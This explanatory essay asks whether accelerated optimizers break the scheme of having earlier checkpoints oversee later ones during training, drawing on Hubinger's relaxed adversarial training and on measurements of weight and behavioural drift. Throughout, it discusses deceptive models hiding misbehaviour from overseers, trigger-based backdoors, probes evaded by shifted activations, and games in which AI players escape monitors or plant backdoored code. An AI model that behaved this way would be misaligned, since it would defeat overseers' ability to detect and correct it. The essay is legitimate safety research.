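# Do accelerated and learned optimizers break incremental oversight of training?

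## The idea that an earlier model can oversee a later one

Incremental oversight is a way of supervising AI training in which an earlier version of a model, usually working with a human and extra tools, repeatedly inspects later versions. It comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Large models are too complicated for a person to understand unaided, and a separate AI brought in to help would need checking too. An earlier version that has already passed inspection seems like a natural helper, since it knows most of what its successor knows and people have some reason to trust it. But if the model changes too much between inspections, the earlier version may no longer be able to judge the later one.

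### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A language model is a formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and large models have many billions of them. Training means searching for good values for these weights. The trainer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training data, and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Augustin-Louis Cauchy pioneered the method in 1847 while working on astronomical calculations, and most machine learning programs still rely heavily on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* (2023).

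One gradient step, in the notation of the online introduction *Gradient Descent and SGD*, replaces the weights θ with

$$\theta - \eta \, \nabla J(\theta)$$

where J is the loss, ∇J its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Double η and the same gradient moves the weights twice as far. In practice the trainer seldom computes the gradient on all the data. A small random batch gives a less accurate gradient for much less computing, so training consists of a great many cheap, slightly noisy steps.

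The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The formula above is the simplest one. Other optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, or give each weight its own step size. How far a step moves the weights therefore depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the gradient at that moment. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Below, M₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a stretch of training, and Mᵢ is the checkpoint i steps later.

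Developers usually train a language model first on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then on narrower material to change how it behaves (fine-tuning). One of the two kinds of fine-tuning that matter for the question of pace is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of a 4,096 by 16 table and a 16 by 4,096 table. The optimizer then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million it would adjust in full fine-tuning. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move but does not by itself limit how far they move.

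The other kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to, say, a math problem, a program checks which are right, and the optimizer makes the right ones more likely. No human reads the answers, and the training signal doesn't reflect how the model arrived at them.

There are two obvious ways to express how far apart two checkpoints are. Weight distance treats each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension per weight and takes the straight-line distance between the points. Behavioural distance compares what the two checkpoints do with the same inputs, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible outputs x it is

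$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q gives low probability to things that P makes likely. If P gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, while Q splits them evenly, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For language models, researchers average it over many prompts, which matters for oversight because an average can hide large differences on rare prompts. If two checkpoints agree everywhere except on one prompt in a million, where their divergence is 10, their average divergence is only 0.00001.

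### Amplification

The proposal to use earlier checkpoints as overseers grew out of amplification, an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. For example, someone checking a long program for security holes could ask M about each function in turn and combine the answers, which should give a better result than anything M would produce in one go. In the version Hubinger calls imitative amplification, the trainer then teaches M to give the amplified answers directly, amplifies the improved M, and repeats the process. The human need not be present throughout, because M can stand in on some of the questions.

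Amp(M), a human helped by a previous version of the model, can also inspect the current version. In what Hubinger calls intermittent oversight, it does this every time the target of imitation changes, using transparency tools (methods for reading a model's internals) and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

This arrangement guarantees only that the overseer is at least as strong as anything the model has been learning to imitate. The model can still end up stronger than its targets, for instance by finding a more compact way of doing what they do, and Hubinger notes that this kind of training has to achieve such compression to be practical. Even an overseer stronger than the model could miss deception if hiding it turns out to be easier than finding it. Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch deception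 as soon as it starts, since a model that has become deceptive may begin to hide the evidence.

### The recursion problem and the oversight problem

Hubinger had worked on the mechanics a year earlier at OpenAI, with Christiano as mentor. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) aims to guarantee that a model behaves "acceptably", a much lower bar than behaving well. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. The standard should exclude conduct so harmful that even one instance would be too many.

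Testing alone is a poor guarantee of that. Suppose a model has some fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving on each use, and it has passed n tests without a slip. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests and before a billion uses, that comes to 99.9%. Hubinger acknowledges that the starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats tests and real uses as alike, and a deceptive model would look for differences between them. Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number. Testers can't write a test that includes those factors, because the number is too large for anyone to have factored.

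Christiano's remedy is to relax the tester's job. The tester need only describe a dangerous situation ("the input contains the factors of RSA-2048") without producing an example of it. Hubinger's version attaches a penalty to each model, in essence a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{the described situation arises in use}) \times P(M \text{ misbehaves, given that it does})$$

In this expression, Amp(M) writes the description, estimates how likely the situation is, and estimates how M would behave in it. Since Amp(M) is a human consulting M, the model is to a large extent overseeing itself, which creates two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable when M is not. The oversight problem is how an overseer that is trying to do the right thing can turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one, and it would remain even if the recursion problem were solved.

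*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* spends most of its length on the second problem and concludes that nearly everything depends on transparency. The overseer has to know more about M than M knows about itself, or at least more about the parts that bear on safety. It is enough, though, that a bad model can never convince the overseer that it is good, even if the overseer never becomes convinced that it is bad. An overseer that starts out unsure, and stays unsure about anything it cannot interpret, will refuse to pass a model that has changed beyond its understanding. This would delay training, perhaps so much that nobody would use the method, but it would not let a dangerous model through. A fast-changing model therefore threatens the scheme when the overseer no longer understands the model but is still confident in its own judgment.

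### Overseeing a stretch of r steps

Hubinger offers a way around the recursion problem. The guarantee has to hold only along the paths that training could actually take, not for every possible model, so the procedure doesn't have to work on a thoroughly deceptive model if it prevents one from ever arising. If the trainer always builds the overseer from an older checkpoint that people are confident in, the remaining requirement is that the current model cannot reach the point of deceiving that overseer between inspections.

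Let r be the minimum number of steps after which oversight by a given checkpoint starts to fail. Take r = 1,000, and suppose people trust M₀. The scheme then runs like this:

1. The trainer takes 999 ordinary steps and saves the checkpoints M₁ to M₉₉₉.
2. At step 999, one step before its judgement could start to fail, Amp(M₀) inspects the sequence. (In general Amp(Mᵢ) does so at step i + r − 1.)
3. It searches by halves. If M₉₉₉ is unacceptable, it looks at a checkpoint near the middle; if that one is fine, the trouble entered in the second half, and the overseer looks at the middle of that. About ten inspections are enough to find the step at which unacceptable behaviour came in.
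4. The trainer goes back to the checkpoint just before that step and trains again from there, in a way that avoids the problem.

If the inspection finds no problems, M₉₉₉ can presumably become the trusted version for the next stretch of training. The scheme resembles a proof by induction, with trust passing from each overseer to the next.

The binary search addresses a flaw in an earlier sketch, which Hubinger gave in a discussion with another researcher. In that sketch, the overseer examined every checkpoint in the stretch. The other researcher found this odd, because a larger r should make the problem easier, yet it gave the overseer more models to examine. Binary search removes most of this work, though it has drawbacks and limits.

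A footnote in the 2019 post defines r as the number of steps before the model can deceive its overseer into thinking it acceptable when it is not, rather than the number before it can become unacceptable. In the example, the model could become unacceptable at step 3 and the scheme would still work, as long as the model could not hide this before step 1,000.

That definition makes r awkward to use, because when a trainer exceeds it, the overseer still reports that all is well. So nobody can find r by watching for failures, and a trainer has to bound it in advance from other evidence, such as how often the overseer misses deliberately planted faults.

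r is measured in steps, but steps vary in size. Suppose a new optimizer changes the model as much in 50 steps as the old one did in 1,000. If the overseer's reach depends on how much the model has changed, inspecting every 999 steps is now about twenty times too infrequent. In principle, inspecting every 49 steps fixes a uniform speed-up like this. Oversight then costs roughly the same per unit of progress, though it makes up a larger share of a training run that is now cheaper. More frequent inspection doesn't help when a single step takes the model beyond the overseer's reach, because there is no earlier point at which to inspect it.

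Even if the model were trained directly on the overseer's verdict, oversight would still depend on how fast the model changes. Hubinger compares periodic inspection, which may have to catch deception after it has arisen, with a penalty at every step, which pushes the model away from deception throughout training. With the penalty, however, the optimizer may find a way to satisfy the overseer without meeting the condition being checked, making the model's internals harder to read. Both methods need an accurate verdict on the current model, so an overseer that has fallen behind undermines both.

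### Where the chain begins

The trusted checkpoint M₀ cannot be the model at the very start of training, although that would be ideal. If oversight ran from the first step, somebody would notice if the model became even slightly misaligned, and training could avoid the deceptive regions of weight space entirely. But a freshly initialised network has random weights, so it makes little sense to call it aligned or misaligned. Transparency tools find no coherent features in it because there are none, and adversarial inputs produce only random text.

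A random network cannot help with oversight, because an overseer built from a model has to produce coherent text and have some idea of what people find acceptable, and a model gets both from pretraining. A human is far more capable than a random network, but that does not help when the network has no meaningful behavior to oversee.

Some pretraining therefore has to happen first without this kind of oversight, so the chain of trust begins with a model that nobody has checked in the way the scheme requires. For the early stages, Hubinger proposes relying on people, since a human with good interpretability tools should be able to understand simple models with little help. This works only if there is a period when the model is developed enough to interpret but still too weak to deceive a person. A faster optimizer shortens that period, at least as measured in training steps.

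### "Slow and continuous"

The assumption about pace became explicit in the same discussion that produced the binary search, while Hubinger was still writing the 2019 post. The other researcher worried less about a scheming model than about the training process. Gradient descent searches for whatever earns a good verdict, so it could happen to find a line of thought that triggers a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even though the model had no plan of attack for the overseer to detect.

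Hubinger replied that he expected the training process to be "quite a lot dumber" than the model, so the most worrying attacks would come from the model. The other researcher had three objections. A dumb process with enough computing power might eventually find every attack. Advances in machine learning could make the process smarter, and amplification is supposed to use such advances to stay competitive. In the early rounds, the model and overseer are both so weak that even a moderately clever training process would be smarter than both.

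Hubinger then partly conceded the point about "dumb" and relied on speed instead. He wrote that one need only assume that training will be "slow and continuous", so that there is always some previous model whose amplified version can oversee the current one. Asked why that assumption was safe, he said he would be fairly surprised if future machine learning techniques were not smooth in this way.

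The reply was that people can sometimes optimize things without being slow and continuous, so algorithms that do the same must exist. Somebody could invent such an algorithm, or a dumber kind of machine learning could produce it. As an illustration, the reply described ordinary gradient descent with added pattern recognizers that can tell where training is heading and "jump directly there".

Hubinger's reason is a forecast about the field, and it was sensible in 2019, when practically everyone trained neural networks by small gradient steps. But Hubinger doesn't identify anything about learning itself that would keep training smooth. The first half of the reply is weaker than it looks. An engineer who leaps to a new design changes the design all at once, but that does not show that the engineer's brain could be rewired all at once, which is the closer parallel to changing a model's weights.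 The second half requires only that the path of training be predictable enough to extrapolate, and researchers have since built methods that predict later weights from earlier ones.

A jump, unlike mere speed, would also remove the intermediate checkpoints that the r-step scheme depends on. If the weights go from M₀ straight to something like M₉₉₉, the binary search has no checkpoints between them to search, and the trainer can go back only to M₀. The overseer also loses the model's history, which is useful evidence. One of the hard cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is a model that has learned to predict what the overseer will object to and misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. Seeing how the prediction formed during training helps distinguish that model from one that uses the same prediction to behave well.

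### Four conditions inside one assumption

"Slow and continuous" runs together several claims that can come apart. For an earlier checkpoint to oversee a later one, four things would ideally hold:

1. The weights move only a little at each step.
2. The model's behaviour changes only a little between inspections.
3. The overseer's judgement and tools, which people developed on earlier checkpoints, still give correct answers about the later one.
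4. Nothing dangerous can both arise and become hidden within one oversight interval, the number of steps between two inspections.

An optimizer most directly controls the first. Hubinger's r depends on the fourth and, to a large extent, the third. Small steps in the weights do not guarantee small changes in the other three.

Suppose a model's chance of carrying out a harmful request depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of a million internal signals. Each signal is +1 or −1, and each weight is typically about 0.01 in size. At a score of −5 the model complies 0.7% of the time, and at +5 it complies 99.3% of the time. Suppose one training step then raises each weight by 0.00001 where the signal is +1 and lowers it by the same amount where the signal is −1. Each change adds 0.00001 to the score, so a million of them add 10, enough to take the model from almost always refusing to almost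 always complying. Yet the weight vector has moved by only about 0.1% of its length. The change follows the gradient of the score, so its direction is not contrived. A real step seldom changes one decision this much, because it averages over a batch of different examples, but keeping the step small does not rule it out.

Next, suppose those million signals all stay at zero unless the request contains a certain twenty-digit string. The same small step leaves the answer to every ordinary request unchanged, because the altered weights are multiplied only by zeros. KL divergence is therefore zero on any set of prompts without the string, and by that measure the second condition holds perfectly. Yet in one step the model has acquired a dangerous response to the string. With plain gradient descent this can happen only if a training example contains the string, so it is more a problem of bad data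 than of chance. An overseer that relies on sampling the model's answers would miss the change, though one that reads the weights might notice it.

The third condition can fail even when the model's behaviour stays the same on every possible input. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Suppose a probe flags a reply as dishonest whenever one activation is below zero, and that activation is −0.001 for dishonest replies and +0.001 for honest ones. Further training adds 0.002 to the activation, and the next layer learns to subtract 0.002, so the model's outputs don't change. But the activation is now +0.001 for dishonest replies and +0.003 for honest ones, so the probe no longer flags any reply as dishonest.

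Weight distance can also overstate how much a network has changed. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the function it computes.

Unlike the others, the fourth condition depends as much on the inspection schedule as on the model. A trainer who doubts that it holds can shorten the interval between inspections from a thousand steps to a hundred, or to ten, though this takes more computing and human time. The interval can't be shorter than one step, so if a model can become dangerous and hide it in a single step, more frequent inspection cannot help. The overseer then has to be good enough to judge the model even after so large a change.

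## How far ordinary training moves a model

Incremental oversight requires a model's weights and behaviour to change only slightly between inspections. Anyone with two checkpoints and some text can measure both changes.

For the weights, the natural yardstick is the relative weight change between the checkpoint at step t and the one k steps later:

$$\frac{\|\theta_{t+k} - \theta_t\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

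The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). A result of 0.01 means the model has moved by 1% of the length of its weight vector. Without the division, a large model would seem to move further than a small one just because it has more weights.

For behaviour, the yardstick is KL divergence on fixed inputs. Choose a set S of contexts, each a prompt with perhaps part of an answer, and average over it:

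$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} D_{KL}\big(\pi_{t+k}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here π_t(· | s) is checkpoint t's distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy.

The figures below can safely be compared within a study but not across studies, partly because the units vary. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with 1 nat equal to 1.44 bits. Some studies divide by the number of tokens, others by the number of bytes of text. An English token is about four bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte is roughly 0.28 nats per token. Even after conversion, the figures may differ because one study scored web pages and another scored a model's own answers to math problems. The result also depends on the order of the two checkpoints in the formula.

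*LoGRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, shows that KL has zero slope where two policies coincide. As a result, KL grows with the square of a small step's size, while the probabilities of individual tokens change in proportion to it. Suppose each step alone produces a KL of 0.000001. A thousand such steps in random directions produce a total KL of about 0.001. A thousand in the same direction produce a million times the KL of one step, or about 1, as long as the approximation holds. A step-by-step log of KL looks the same in both runs, so an overseer has to measure KL from the last trusted checkpoint.

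### How far Adam can carry a weight

Developers train most language models with the optimizer Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. Leaving out small corrections, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

If the gradient doubles, m and √v both double and the step stays the same. When the gradient keeps its sign and size, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate η. When the gradient keeps flipping sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, and the step is smaller. A sudden large gradient can push a step above η, because the two averages react at different speeds. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put a conservative ceiling of ten times the learning rate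 on any one step at common settings. (Muon, a newer rival to AdamW, sizes its steps for a whole table of weights at a time.)

For realistic numbers, take the recipe that Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, used to pretrain a model of 1.4 billion weights: AdamW for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaks at 0.0003. A weight that moves by the full learning rate in one direction for 1,000 steps travels

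$$1000 \times 0.0003 = 0.3$$

If each step instead goes up or down at random, the typical distance is

$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.0003 \approx 0.0095$$

which is 32 times less. For a weight that starts at 0.02, that is the difference between moving fifteen times its own size and moving half of it. Reinforcement learning uses much lower rates. At Miahi and Belilovsky's 0.000003, the same weight would move by 15% of its size on the straight path and 0.5% on the random one.

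Real training falls somewhere in between, though some RLVR runs follow a nearly straight line. An overseer therefore can't infer much from the learning rate about how far a model has moved. An optimizer whose steps cancel out less can move the weights much further at the same learning rate.

### A thousand steps of pretraining

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of pretraining. They saved them at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used them to measure how fast behaviour changes in models of 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. They computed how probable each checkpoint made each of 10,000 texts. For two checkpoints p and q, their estimate is

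$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big]$$

where the variance runs over the texts x. Dividing by the average text length of 972 bytes, and converting from nats, gives bits per byte.

| What Kishino and colleagues compared | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early but after warm-up | 0.05–0.1 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.01–0.05 |
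| The 410-million-weight Pythia trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 |
| Various models before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Various models before and after compression to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 |

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. KL between successive checkpoints was much larger during warm-up, even though those checkpoints are far less than 1,000 steps apart. After about step 10,000, KL stayed within a narrow range for every model size. So an oversight interval that suits the end of pretraining would be far too long for the beginning.

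The figures from late in training are encouraging for incremental oversight. A checkpoint from 1,000 steps earlier behaves more like the current model than a Pythia of any other size does, and more than the same model trained from another seed. If the overseer should resemble the model it inspects, an earlier checkpoint looks like a better choice than a smaller trusted model. But compressing that checkpoint to 8 bits to save money may change its behaviour more than the 1,000 steps of training did.

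The weights keep moving even as the behaviour settles. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance from the starting weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it would in a random walk. KL grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only 1.6 times the KL. Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings produce the same outputs, so the weights can move while the function hardly changes.

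The low exponent also means that inspecting every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000 would reduce the KL between inspections by only about 37%. Much of the change over 10,000 steps has already happened within the first 1,000 of them, though part of it is successive checkpoints swinging back and forth. What happens within those 1,000 steps is unknown, because Pythia's late checkpoints are at least 1,000 steps apart. The exponent also rose with model size, from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest, which may mean that larger models settle less.

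These figures also describe only training that went well. Kishino and colleagues excluded two of the nine seeds for the smallest model because of loss spikes, and one checkpoint of another model because its weights were anomalous. An overseer would most want to inspect these episodes.

### What clipping and KL penalties hold back

After pretraining, change is usually measured from the model at the start of fine-tuning. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tracked token-level KL from the base model during reinforcement learning on several tasks. Putting some of the learning into an automatically improved prompt cut the KL by up to 70% at equal reward. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured a related quantity for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The log-probability that the model gave to the correct answers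 on test questions fell by 0.15 nats per token on one task and by 1.47 on another.

In reinforcement learning, two devices commonly limit such drift. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) introduced clipping, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard method for RLVR, inherited it. The trainer compares the current probability of a sampled answer y to prompt x with its probability under a recent snapshot of the model:

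$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

A is the advantage, which in GRPO measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. With ε = 0.2, making a good answer more likely increases the objective only until the answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. Past that point the objective is flat, so the answer contributes no gradient. The ratio can still rise further because of updates from other answers.

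The clipping limit also resets, because training periodically refreshes the snapshot it is measured against, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains. If a token's probability rises by the permitted factor of 1.2 in each of 50 rounds, it grows by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which is enough to take it from 0.01% to 91%. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on KL from clipping, but that limit applies to only one small step.

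A KL penalty can look back further. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the trainer maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where r is the reward and π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Because the reference doesn't move, drift keeps costing something for the whole run. But β sets a price, not a limit. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.04. A model that starts out right once in a million tries could become right every time at a KL of 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million. The penalty for that is 0.55, so the change is well worth making.

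Some training runs don't penalize a model's total drift from its starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some versions of GRPO use the current policy as the reference, so the penalty no longer measures drift over the whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky follow recent practice and omit the penalty.

Where the KL penalty does apply, a model can change its answers while keeping the penalty small. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Since the penalty adds up token by token, changing a few tokens of the final answer adds less to it than changing a long chain of reasoning, so the objective favours a model that reasons much as before but reaches a different conclusion. The penalty also covers only the model's responses. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026)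 tracked the probability that a model assigned to the text of its training questions. The KL on that text rose steadily, while the KL on the model's responses stayed nearly flat.

### Few weights and small KL

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for changing few of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, for example, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates written answers, left 6.8% of Tulu-3-8B's weights unchanged, while preference tuning left 76% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues compared a wider set of public models and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

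Much of the apparent sparsity of training updates, in which most weights seem unchanged, comes from rounding. This weakens the case for an overseer to concentrate on the weights that visibly change. Training software usually runs models in bfloat16, a number format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. The software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where smaller changes accumulate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 has to move in the same direction for 26 full steps before its bfloat16 value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% showed no change in bfloat16. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit numbers and got the same performance with no sparsity.

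The share of weights left nearly unchanged also shrinks over time. *PRISM* (2026) found that the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5–6% at step 960. The weights covered most of their total distance in the first 200 to 400 steps, so here too the early steps need the closest watching. Part of the original finding still holds. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods, and the sets of weights these runs changed overlapped more than chance would predict. An overseer might use that overlap to decide which weights to check first.

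The claim about behaviour has held up better. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on math, science questions and tool use, with reinforcement learning and with SFT. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model in KL and forgot less of what the model could do before. They call this tendency "RL's Razor". In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among things it already tends to write, whereas SFT pulls it towards text from elsewhere. In a simplified setting, they prove that training ends at

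$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and P* contains the policies within the model's reach that always earn the reward.

Under the theorem, π† is the nearest such policy, but it may still be far away if every way of earning the reward requires a large change in behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show that π† is a good policy. Exploiting a weak spot in the checking program might be the smallest change that earns the reward.

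Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which measurement best predicts forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. With language models, KL accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link in its own runs, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger KL came with less forgetting. KL still looks like a better measure for an overseer than weight change, but not one to rely on alone.

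### Equal accuracy, very different distances

Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients. The trainer makes a few dozen copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on a 4-billion-weight model, trained in turn on arithmetic puzzles, math, chemistry and reading comprehension.

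The model reached 75.1% accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles when trained with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. After all four tasks, the distances were 173 for evolution strategies and 1.84 for GRPO.

Nearly all of the larger distance is accumulated noise. Most directions in weight space have no effect on the score, so in those directions the method takes a random walk, with an expected squared distance of

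$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\, T}{N}$$

for step size α, d weights, T steps and N noisy copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30) and 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, almost exactly what they measured. They also blended the two trained models in several proportions and found no serious drop in accuracy along the way.

KL ranks the two methods differently depending on the inputs. On the arithmetic puzzles, evolution strategies had moved the model by 0.21 nats and GRPO by 0.38, even though evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far. On other tasks the order reversed. Training on math shifted the chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO, though such side effects varied a lot between runs. By the end, the model trained with evolution strategies had lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO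 model had gained 0.8. An overseer could not have judged those side effects accurately from weight distance or from KL on the training task.

A small weight change can also accompany a large change in performance. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning on math. The main layers moved by about 0.1% of their length, but when the model reasoned at length before answering, its score on a competition-math exam fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

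### What the average leaves out

Fine-tuning barely changes a model's predictions at most token positions in a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after RLVR token by token, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The few that differed mattered, since inserting a small number of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it.

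The difference between a model before and after training often lies in the first few words of its output. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model solved 41.7% of problems alone and 77.7% when it continued from an opening written by its RL-trained successor. The successor solved only 43.7% when it continued from an opening written by the base model. If two models differ by 2 nats on each of ten opening tokens and not at all on the other 7,000, the average difference is 0.003 nats per token, which most people would read as no change.

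Averaging over tasks can do the same. In Yuan's preference-tuning runs, accuracy at extracting facts from financial documents stayed almost the same, while accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. The rejected answers in the training data also became less likely by about 14 nats per token, a factor of more than a million. That was measured in the 4-bit arithmetic of the training run; at 16 bits, the effect was less than half as large in nats. KL measured on a model's own answers barely changes when this happens, because the model no longer writes the text it has learned to avoid.

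An overseer can deal with some of this by reporting the largest differences as well as the mean, and by reporting each task separately. Changes on rare prompts are harder to detect. If a model's behaviour has changed on one prompt in a million, a fixed set of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of containing any of those prompts. If it contains none, no summary of the results can show the change.

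## How much change an overseer can tolerate

An overseer can examine a later checkpoint by judging its outputs or by reading its activations. Judging outputs means deciding whether the model's answers, code or reasoning are acceptable, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the overseer. To read activations, the overseer applies a tool such as a probe to the numbers inside the model. The tool can stop working when those numbers shift, even if the earlier and later checkpoints are equally capable.

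### Judging a more capable model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They had a range of language models play both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one Mafia player (the Houdini) among them.
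- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini plants a fault in a program. The program must still pass its tests, go wrong on an input of the Houdini's choosing, and get past the Guard's audit.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

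From the win rates, they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

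General ability helped Guards and Houdinis unequally. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but barely better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved, but Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, but only because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to catch than those written by less capable models.

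Engels and colleagues then chained the contests. A Guard checks a slightly stronger model, that model becomes the next Guard, and so on until the chain reaches the target. The chain succeeds only if every check does. For a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and with the best number of checks, they estimate that the whole chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would score by flipping a coin.

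These are extrapolations from lines fitted to the single games. The one for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the game results, since even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The estimate also depends on where along the two fitted lines the chain begins, because their slopes differ.

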